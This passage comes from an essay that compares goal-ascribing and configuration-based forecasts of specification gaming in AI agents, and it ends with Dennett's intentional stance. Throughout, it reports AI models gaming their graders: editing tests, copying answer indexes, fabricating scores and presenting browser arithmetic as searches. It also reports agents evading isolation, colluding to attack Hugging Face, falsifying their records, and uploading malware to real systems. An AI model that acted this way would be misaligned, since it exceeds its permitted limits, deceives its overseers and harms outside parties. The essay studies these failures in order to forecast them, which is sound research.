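The 87 percent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, which suggests that it already behaved as if its score depended on finishing. The early checkpoint is harder to interpret because both sets of documents pushed its rate well below its starting level, probably by dwelling on honesty and promises. The difference between the two sets' effects is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

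These results favour the forecaster who ascribes a goal. The promise, tool and coding task were the same for every copy, so someone who examined only the task would have predicted no difference between them. The direction of the change would have been predicted by someone who thought the late checkpoint wanted its grader's approval and knew what it had read.

A defender of configuration descriptions can reply that the documents are training data, and the training recipe is part of the configuration. But there were as many documents about the leadership as about the grader, so the defender also has to explain why the ones about the grader had more influence. One explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to reward, and information about what the grader rewards is useful in almost every task. This fits the rise between checkpoints. It also makes the configuration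 description much more like an ascription of belief, because the forecast now depends on what the model has learned about its grader, true or false.

### Models that had learned to edit their tests

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models for the experiment. Both had learned to edit test files during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues were not involved in that training, so the models provided an independent check on their method.

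On comprehensions, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and the version that edited tests shifted by 86. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. This is consistent with Redwood's earlier observation that gpt-oss-120b learned faster in training and reasoned more openly about reward.

As with closed routes, ascribing a goal lets a forecaster make predictions that go beyond the record of past exploits. A forecaster who thought these models had learned to please graders could predict that they would change how they built lists, on problems that gave them no reason to touch a test file. The documents never mention the exploits the models had learned. But the effect was small for Kimi, and the results on one of the other coding tasks were too uncertain to be evidence for or against the prediction.

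Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers a rival account of the goal. It speculates that models seek apparent success, meaning that they try to look as if they have performed well, and that much of their behaviour comes from a "kludge" of motivations and more specific habits. The broken promises fit this account, since a finished task looks like success. The quotation marks fit it less well, because double quotation marks don't make a program look less finished. But a kludge would help to explain why the effect varied so much between kinds of task.

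### What the documents may have changed

The main weakness of the method is that training on documents produces a new model, while the conclusions are about the original one. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the two broadly on unrelated prompts, so the training could have changed more than the intended belief. The method's success on models with known targets makes this less worrying, but the researchers trained those targets into the models with fairly little training, which may have instilled only surface patterns.

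The measure also shows only whether the grader has more influence than users or the leadership, so it would miss some other authority with more influence than any of them, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. A small gap is hard to interpret, because a model may recall the documents when asked about them but fail to apply them during a task. The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming problems. Future models might notice that someone had planted a belief and hide how they would act on it.

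Other evidence comes from the model's internal activations rather than from documents. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model represents more and less hackable environments differently. When Anthropic steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. That is hard to explain if the representation didn't influence what the model did. But the result doesn't establish that the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake, since a model with some other goal would also need to keep track of its grader.

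The researchers also looked at the models' written reasoning. On the tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed some of these actions. Højmark and colleagues quote some striking passages. In one, a user asks for an odd number and the model gives an even one because a note reveals that the grader rewards even numbers. They label the passages as cherry-picked and base their conclusions on the comparison between copies, which is roughly what Summerfield and colleagues had asked for.

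### Describing an exploit as permitted

Inoculation prompting changes what a model reads about an exploit during training but leaves the reward for the exploit unchanged. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that they had taught a model about ways to reward hack and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production work. The model learned to exploit the environments. It also began to misbehave in ways that had little to do with passing tests, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage, including sabotage of the experiment's code.

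When the training prompts described reward hacking as acceptable, the model no longer generalised from exploits to this wider misbehaviour. The natural explanation in terms of beliefs is that a model learns from cheating against instructions, but not from cheating with permission, that it is the sort of system that defies people. A forecaster who considered only which actions earned reward would have expected both models to behave the same way.

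A description of the configuration that includes the prompts can support a better forecast. The model may have learned to exploit tests only when the prompt permits it. If so, the misbehaviour should return whenever something in a new situation resembles the training prompt.

Later evidence lends this some support. According to Højmark and colleagues, inoculation prompting solves only part of the problem and can still lead to undesirable generalisation. The 2026 work they cite found that common interventions can hide misalignment, which then appears only when certain triggers are present. Similarly, after ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, the Anthropic model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

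Someone who ascribes beliefs to the model can explain the triggers' effect by supposing that they make the model believe it has permission again. Researchers could test this against the alternative, a learned association, by giving the same permission in very different words from the training prompt. The reworded permission should still produce the behavior if the model believes it is permitted, but should have less effect if the model has learned to associate the behavior with the original wording.

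### With a grader in sight and without one

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers described a model they call Hacker-Opus. They trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 by reinforcement learning on 80 production environments they knew were hackable, to see what might happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

The model, Hacker-Opus, learned to exploit the environments, and went much further in tests of its behaviour. In one simulated cybersecurity exercise, the researchers told it that it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target. It described another organisation's infrastructure as real, then attacked it anyway. In a simulation based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, it stole credentials and tried to take over the grader. In another simulation, it went ahead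 with an attack even after finding notes from an earlier agent that had considered a similar one and stopped for ethical reasons.

The model was trained from a snapshot that never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations. This control condition, which many stories about scheming lack, links the attacks to the added training.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or in which no misbehaviour would have earned a high score. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task in hand. They conclude that it would be very hard to notice anything wrong with the model using ordinary behavioural tests.

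All of this fits the single ascription that the model wants a high score on its current task. That ascription implies that the model will misbehave where doing so would raise its score and behave normally elsewhere. It also fits the model's willingness to tamper with its own reward function, although Turner had argued that training by reward need not produce such willingness. The model's written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, but a model trained with reinforcement learning might write such things even if they don't cause its actions.

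The configuration forecaster can reasonably point out that all 80 environments had graders with known flaws, and that training rewarded the model for exploiting them. It would not be surprising if the learned behaviour appeared only in situations that resemble those environments. On this account, a visible grader is a cue, much as the right-hand end of the level was for the CoinRun agent.

The two explanations predict different behavior when researchers change only the grader in a scenario. The tests in which Hacker-Opus behaved well differed from the cybersecurity simulations in several ways, including the task, the tools and the opportunity to profit. A cleaner experiment would run the same simulation three times, once with a grader that checks the answer, once with no grader, and once with a grader whose score depends on staying within the permitted targets. A model whose goal is a high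 score should attack only in the first run, while a model that reacts to the mere presence of a grader should also attack in the third.

Anthropic's two models had both learned to exploit coding environments, but only the earlier one went on to engage in sabotage and form malicious goals. The models had different starting points, and the researchers had given the earlier one knowledge of reward hacking beforehand. Neither forecaster can therefore predict how far misbehaviour will spread just from knowing that a model was trained on exploits.

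### Asking an agent not to cheat

The easiest experiment is to change an instruction. METR added instructions against cheating to some of its tasks in 2025 and found that they barely changed how often the agent cheated. Rogero reports that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning.

This result is what we would expect from an agent that wants to pass, and it counts against the view that an agent wants to do what its user intends and cheats only when it misunderstands. If misunderstanding caused the cheating, a plain instruction should have stopped it.

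One would also expect this from the configuration. In one of the tasks where METR found very high rates, which BlueDot describes in an account of an attempt to reproduce them, the agent must speed up a script that finetunes a model while keeping the resulting weights the same, within a tolerance. An instruction to be honest doesn't change how the grader measures the running time or compares the weights, so every way of getting a high score is still available.

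Neither explanation covers every model, since the warning in Roth and colleagues' tests made GPT-5.6 Sol cheat less and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheat more.

### Closing routes and adding work

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) changed the environment while keeping the models the same. The benchmark gives agents multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs, and includes shortcuts like those often found in real testing systems. Every task also has an honest solution.

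One task is to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. The honest method takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 used two. It listed the files in its folder, found an index meant for the grader, and copied the answers from it. Another task is to train and evaluate a small prediction model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the code that checked submissions, saw that it never opened the file containing the trained model, and submitted an empty file with made-up scores.

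Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting access to files, protecting the grader, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The share of successful runs hardly changed, at 83.2 percent before and 82.8 percent after.

Configuration descriptions clearly succeed here. A forecaster could have predicted most of the fall by noting which ways of getting the score were removed by the changes, without ascribing goals to any of the 13 models.

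With the index gone, the same agent that had copied from it solved the log problem properly. This is consistent with a desire to pass, because an agent with that desire should look for another way once its favourite route is closed, and the honest solution was another way. To find out whether agents look for substitute exploits, a researcher has to make honest work difficult as well as remove the original exploit.

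A second experiment came closer to this. Each step in the benchmark has a harder variant with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and extra checks. The harder variants raise the median number of tool uses in a successful honest run from 12 to 23. According to Thaman, the available exploits stay the same.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder variants |
|---|---|---|
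| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two that started at zero are too small to be reliable on their own, so the evidence comes from the pattern across models.

An audit that only lists possible exploits would predict no change, since the list is the same for both variants. To predict the change, a description of the configuration must also include how much effort the honest route takes. Thaman offers such an account, in which exploits emerge when they are simpler than honest solutions for an agent searching in its usual way. Ascribing a desire to pass with little effort leads to the same forecast, so the experiment doesn't favour either approach.

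When Thaman joined steps into chains, exploits became much more common once the chains reached five steps. In every type of job, the fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman concludes that agents turn to shortcuts when they have to hand in work without knowing whether it is right. The added length could also explain some of the increase, but the rate levelled off at six and seven steps, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. Putting the hidden check at the second step would separate the two effects.

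The agents' written reasoning gives little help in choosing between the forecasts. Among models that reveal their reasoning, 72 percent of runs with an exploit included an explicit justification, which tended to present the shortcut as ordinary efficiency. The agent that invented its scores wrote that it should prioritise a valid submission because time was short. An agent that wants to pass could reason this way, but so could one that doesn't clearly know which shortcuts are legitimate.

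### The same tasks for different models

The remaining design keeps the environment fixed and changes the model. Thaman's benchmark includes a particularly useful pair, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and were first trained on the same text. V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6 percent of tasks and R1-Zero 13.9 percent, and the difference was large in all four types of task.

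The rest of their later training differed too, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, but its result agrees with those from the four pairs of open models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared. A forecaster who knew only the training recipes could have predicted which DeepSeek model would exploit more. Someone who ascribes goals can agree and add that reinforcement learning gave R1-Zero a desire to score, but in this case adding the desire doesn't improve the forecast.

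In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares many current models on the same tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, reports the same figures.

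The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. As with the folder of answers in Roth and colleagues' tests, an audit of the tasks alone would not have revealed this difference. It is the clearest evidence that it helps to know something about the model as well.

The difference between the two models' rates isn't yet evidence for ascribing goals. Saying after the fact that Gemini 3.8 Flash wants high scores more than GPT-6.2 Astra does only restates the rates. The configuration forecaster can also say after the fact that the companies trained their models differently. Outsiders don't know the training recipes in enough detail to derive a rate from them, so in practice both forecasters would have to rely on each model's past behaviour.

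Past behaviour on a different kind of test may mislead forecasters. The tracker also measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 models resisted these attacks best, while another Google model had the highest rate of reward hacking among the models iAfrica lists. This contrast between different models shows little about any one of them, but it suggests that a developer's name is a poor basis for a forecast.

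An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show whether a model exploits a few scenarios often or many scenarios rarely, which a forecaster needs to know. If the scenarios count equally, a model that exploited one scenario every time and never exploited the others would score 4 percent, close to the figure for the two Claude models. A model that exploited every scenario one time in 25 would get the same score. For the first model, a forecaster should look for the flaw in that one scenario and check whether the next task shares it. For the second, the best forecast for almost any new task is about 4 percent.

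## Forecasts checked against later behaviour

A forecast such as "about 4 percent on the next task" becomes evidence for or against a method once someone records it and then counts how often the behaviour occurs. Two projects in 2026 compared forecasts with outcomes on a large scale, one for exploits during training and one for misbehaviour after release, and neither started by ascribing goals to the model.

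### Simulating a training run

Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that forecasts the onset of exploits without running the training in question. Onset is the training step at which exploits first make up half of the sampled attempts. They tested SimHack on just under a thousand programming problems, with one of two weak graders. With the first, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will check its code but never sees that function, so it can write its own version that approves anything. The second accepts any code that passes the examples printed in the problem, so the model can pass by hard-coding the answers to those examples.

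SimHack contains no language model. For each problem, it keeps three probabilities: that an attempt will be correct, that it will be an exploit, and that it will be something else. The researchers estimate the starting values by sampling the model before training. The simulator then repeats two operations:

1. For each problem in the batch, it draws as many attempts as the real training would make, using the current probabilities.
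2. It uses the results to update the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch.

The update works on log-odds. Let Δ be the amount by which training has so far shifted the log-odds of a behaviour on one problem, relative to "something else". Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule is

Δ at the next step = Δ + η(A·Δ + b),

where η is the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens a shift that has already begun, and b adds a new push, which may come from exploits on quite different problems. Both depend on how the attempts just drawn scored compared with other attempts at the same problem.

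Suppose that one of sixteen attempts is an exploit that gets full marks. If the other fifteen fail, the exploit's reward is nearly four standard deviations above the average. If eight of them are correct, its reward is less than one standard deviation above the average, because correct solutions also get full marks. This may explain why giving the model easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when there are few correct solutions to reduce the exploits' advantage.

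The simulator has to learn A and b from real runs. In the main test, the researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then had it forecast onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. They compared 100 simulated runs of each recipe with ten real ones. The real runs came from a collection of 325. SimHack's median onset differed from the real one by 11.3 percent on average, and its ranking of the recipes correlated at 0.85 with the real ranking.

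Estimates from five real runs of each recipe did worse, with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67. Five runs are a small sample because onset varies so much between identical runs. The recipe with the lowest learning rate slightly lowers the average error of both methods, because each had zero error on it. This is probably because none of its runs reached onset, in which case the scoring uses the last step. Without that recipe, the error is 26.9 percent for the five-run estimates and 12.9 percent for the other method.

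The initial exploit rate could not have ranked the recipes, because all eight started from the same model.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose four new orders for the problems, then trained real models on them. On average, onset came almost twice as late with these orders as with four more ordinary ones. This is better evidence than the main test, because they used the forecasts to choose the orders before anyone knew the results. The method also takes fairly little computation. The ten small runs took about 133 hours of processor time, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model.

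But besides a detector for a known exploit, SimHack needs earlier runs on the same problems.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast how a trained but unreleased model will behave. Engineers take recent conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying information, delete the model's last reply and have the new model write another. They then measure how often undesirable behaviour appears in the new replies, and use that rate as the forecast for after release.

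OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, such as lying about tool use. It registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance but made those for earlier models in retrospect. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

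When a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change much better than two simpler methods. One used deliberately difficult prompts, and the other assumed no change in rates. The replays also look like ordinary use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and nearly all of the tasks in some standard benchmarks.

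Replaying old conversations can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10 percent chance of including it. Old conversations also can't show what users will try once a more capable model is available, and replacing a single reply doesn't show where a long exchange would lead.

Agent sessions are harder to replay, because the files and websites the agents used may have changed. OpenAI tried replaying 120,000 sessions in which its own staff had used coding agents, with another language model simulating the tools. At first the simulated sessions were easy to spot. When the simulating model could consult the original files and a database of past tool responses, a model that tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones did little better than chance.

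### A third method

SimHack mostly describes the configuration. It uses the order of the problems, the number of attempts and the learning rate, and it ascribes no goal. It also estimates how quickly exploits will spread once training begins, which a list of flaws such as BenchJack's does not. But A and b are measured from past training, not derived by reading the grader, and a forecaster would have to measure them again for a different set of problems.

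Replaying conversations is better described as a third method, rehearsal. The forecaster puts the model in the situation and counts how often each behaviour occurs, without ascribing goals to it or tracing a path to a score. This is like predicting a chess computer's next move by giving a second copy the same position.

A rehearsal can produce an accurate rate without explaining it, so a forecaster who wants to know what would happen under different instructions has to run another one. A rehearsal's accuracy depends on how closely it copies the real configuration. OpenAI found that differences between the simulated and real environments caused much of the error in its forecasts, especially the largest errors.

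Companies have also published detailed accounts of behaviour that surprised them. Four of these cases illustrate what each kind of forecaster might have predicted the day before.

### Searches that were sums

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as reward hacking. It was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, and the only new kind OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it analysed.

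A forecaster who thought the model wanted to look thorough could have predicted unnecessary searches, but probably not arithmetic in a browser. If someone examining the configuration had found that training gave credit for using the browser and that nothing checked what the model used it for, they could have predicted pointless browser use, though not how often it would happen.

OpenAI says its replays would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This is plausible, because a reviewer only has to recognise an exploit when it appears in a replay, not think of it in advance. But OpenAI made this claim after it knew about the behaviour.

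### The goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for Nerdy's playful style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI later examined, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its uses of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

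This is a mild case of specification gaming, in which a verbal tic earned a reward meant for wit. During training, the tic also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward didn't apply, and grew there by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks its engineers may have strengthened the tic by reusing such answers as examples for further training.

A forecaster who said that the model wanted to please its grader could have predicted playful language from Nerdy, but would have had no reason to expect mentions of goblins anywhere else. Of the four ascriptions considered for the median agent, a habit fits best, but a forecaster can't ascribe a habit of mentioning goblins until the model has started mentioning them.

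Nerdy's instructions would not have helped much either, since a request for playful language could lead to many different tics. Comparing the words in high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same prompts would have worked better. OpenAI did this for "goblin" and "gremlin" once it knew which words to look for. Doing it for every word would have produced a long list that included "goblin".

The next forecast was easier because GPT-5.5's training examples contained many goblins. A forecaster who had searched those examples could have predicted that the model would keep mentioning goblins even though OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Someone who thought the personality was the whole cause would have expected fewer mentions.

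### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent gets software with a known vulnerability and has to use that vulnerability to extract a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Most were copies of an unreleased research model.

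Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) first making the natural assumption that the agents wanted to steal the answers. In fact, within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting calculated flags because they thought the grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI never ran such a check, so an agent that submitted the calculated flag would have got full marks.

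METR used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. The labels overlap, and METR didn't check them in detail. Its analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions, but METR's labels suggest this was the main motive for only about 30 percent of them.

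OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its tests on 7 July after a short pause. A forecaster could have written a prediction that day, with plenty of evidence to draw on. Since May, agents in training had been leaving each other messages and getting around limits on internet access. In late June, agents on the same benchmark had taken control of the shared service, and they later overloaded it.

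Someone examining the configuration could have seen that the agents were still able to write to a shared service, that some had enough budget to run for days, and that ExploitGym's creators thought many of its tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

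But the same forecaster would probably have mispredicted what happened next. The easiest way to get a high score was to calculate the flag and submit it, so anyone who had read the grader would have expected agents to do that and stop.

The attack makes sense only if the agents had a false belief. Dennett's rules allow a forecaster to ascribe one if there is a specific reason for it. The reason here was that the instructions warned agents that other approaches would fail, and agents that read the paper on ExploitGym concluded that the grader would check their records. A forecaster who knew this and assumed that the agents wanted to pass could have predicted that they would try to disguise how they got the flag. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7 percent managed to falsify some of the output in them, mostly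 in small tests.

The instructions and the paper were part of the configuration, but to predict an attack from them, a forecaster has to work out what agents would conclude about a check that didn't exist. This is very close to ascribing a belief, as it was with the invented documents about graders.

A desire to pass doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour, however. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, so that others could learn from the result. Many of these volunteers thought they had already lost their chance to pass because their records showed that they had seen the flag. They therefore had little to lose by helping, but that doesn't explain why they did it.

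The training recipe is a better explanation. OpenAI trains its frontier models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes this training led to their habit of improvising other channels. Serious cases of unauthorised sharing rose sharply in one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI measured this only afterwards. A forecaster who had measured it in June could have predicted some collaboration, but probably not an attack by 700 agents on one company.

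Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But their behaviour depended heavily on the software and instructions around them. After the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's scaffolding and instructions could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure on this benchmark. A forecast made for the test environment would have greatly overstated the danger if applied to ordinary use.

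### Claude and the open connection

Claude models also broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three such incidents and explained that Claude had apparently taken the real targets for part of a simulation. In September, after finding a fourth incident and investigating further, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

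In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this in its reasoning only about 1 percent of the time.

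Anthropic then restarted the model from points near its harmful actions and changed what it read.

| What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the system was real, just before it chose its plan | Said that the system might be real in 88% of trials, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often |
| A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never uploaded the software by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of trials |
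| A reminder of the permitted targets, immediately before its next action | Stopped in 90% of trials |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of trials |

The day before, someone examining the configuration could have found the open connection by trying to load an outside website from the test machine. But an open connection doesn't mean a model will attack anyone. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found only the first three incidents.

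A forecaster might instead have said that Claude wanted to solve the exercise but not to harm real systems. That description partly fits Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The description also seems to fit an internal research model that stopped once it realised its target was real, although that model usually carried on when researchers reran it.

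Mythos 5 fits much less well, since the signs changed what it wrote about its surroundings but not what it did. Perhaps its goal was to solve the exercise unless someone told it plainly that the system was real or out of bounds. That explains the first three rows of the table, but not why the reminder had so much less effect after the model had worked for a few turns. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found it in all three incidents it studied closely. It looks more like a habit of continuing than a change in the model's goal.

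Anthropic's pre-release tests had revealed milder recklessness and biased reasoning, but did not lead it to expect incidents this serious. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution. It has since built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

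### Scoring the four cases

The table below scores each kind of forecaster on the four questions that a forecast of specification gaming can answer. Both forecasters have the information the company had the day before. "Yes" means the method could have led to the right answer. "Partly" means it could have predicted the general kind of behaviour but not its form or scale. A dash means the case provides no real test.

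| Case and method | Where is an exploit possible? | Will the model take it, and how often? | When will exploits dominate training? | How far will it go if the easy route is closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking, goals | No | Partly | – | – |
| Calculator hacking, configuration | Partly | No | – | – |
| Goblins, goals | No | No | – | – |
| Goblins, configuration | Partly | Partly | – | – |
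| Hugging Face, goals | No | Partly | – | Partly |
| Hugging Face, configuration | Partly | Partly | – | No |
| Claude incidents, goals | No | Partly | – | Partly |
| Claude incidents, configuration | Yes | No | – | No |

The column on training is empty because none of the companies reported when the behaviour began. Only SimHack's forecasts address that question, and they don't ascribe goals. In the other columns, examining the configuration is better for finding the flaw, while ascribing goals is better for predicting persistence. On the Hugging Face attack, the goal-based forecaster gets credit for the last question only if they also know what the agents had read about their grader.

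Rehearsal would probably have worked well for the first two cases, which involved frequent behaviour in ordinary conversations. The attack on Hugging Face would have been hard to forecast this way, because it grew out of days of contact between hundreds of agents, and replacing one reply at a time would not have reproduced that contact.

### Hindsight and a fair contest

These scores are judgements made after the event, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. The shared service and the impossible tasks are easy to pick out of everything happening at OpenAI in June now that we know about the attack on Hugging Face. But on 27 June, the staff on duty traced suspicious activity to the same benchmark and the improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

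Hindsight therefore helps the forecaster who examines the configuration as much as the one who ascribes goals. Cotra's account is useful partly because Cotra ascribed the wrong goal even after learning of the attack, and reported the mistake when most people would be tempted to remember having suspected the truth.

Written forecasts protect against this, but none of those described here compares the two methods. OpenAI recorded its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance, but based them on rehearsal. SimHack included real predictions about new orders of problems, but no rival forecast based on goals.

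A fair test would give two teams of forecasters the same configuration, since knowing an agent's goal is of little use without knowing what the agent can access. Only one team would also ascribe goals and beliefs to the agent. Before any agent ran, both teams would fix a list of exploit types and give a probability for each. Their forecasts could then be compared using the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The team with the lower score wins. Suppose one team gives a 60 percent chance that agents will tamper with their records, and the other gives 10 percent. If the agents do tamper, the teams score 0.16 and 0.81 respectively. If they don't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.01.

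The judge should average these scores over many tasks, including some where nothing goes wrong, because a team that always predicts that something will go wrong would have scored very well in July 2026. Comparing both teams with a third entry that repeats each model's previous rate of exploits would show whether either team forecasts better than the past record alone.

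## Whether successful prediction shows that a machine is an agent

Even if the team that ascribes goals won such a contest, that alone wouldn't show that the machines have goals. In *True Believers*, Dennett recalls an electrician explaining that lightning always "wants" the best way to the ground, so you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better and more obvious path. The advice is sound, but few people would conclude that lightning wants anything.

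AI researchers call almost anything an agent if it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A coding agent obviously qualifies. Philosophers usually mean something that acts on its own beliefs and desires, and the argument that some AI systems are agents in this sense has two premises:

1. If people can reliably predict what a system will do, in many different situations, by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, then it has beliefs and desires.
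2. People can predict some of the AI agents that game their specifications in this way.

It follows that those AI agents have beliefs and desires. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Experiments on AI can provide direct evidence for or against Premise 2, which is about particular machines, but none could establish Premise 1, which is about what beliefs are.

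### Dennett's case for the first premise

Dennett describes two opposing views of belief. Realists think having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that other people can guess from the symptoms. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent, so whether someone has a belief depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Dennett thinks both are partly right. He thinks beliefs are objective, but an observer can discern them only by using the intentional stance and can confirm them only by seeing how well it works. Although adopting the stance is a choice, its success is not up to the observer.

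Taken literally, premise 1 implies that far too many things are agents. In Dennett's example, we ascribe to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire, above all, to stay there. These ascriptions correctly predict that the lectern won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and made up its beliefs to fit. He requires an ascription to give us predictive power that we didn't have before.

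This invites another objection, which Dennett credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. If whether we have beliefs depends on what observers can predict without assuming we have them, it seems to depend on how clever the observers are. Suppose Martians knew physics so well that they could predict everything we do from the motions of our particles. They could foresee the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead without supposing that a broker wants anything, just as a good engineer can predict what a thermostat will do from how it works. From their point of view, we would seem to have no beliefs.

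Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real regularity in the world, even if all their predictions were correct. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict exactly how the broker's fingers and vocal cords will move. But the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians don't see what all those movements have in common.

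Dennett then imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers her phone. They hear her say that the caller will be home with the boss within the hour and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and it can't understand how the human made the prediction with so little information.

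### When a pattern is real

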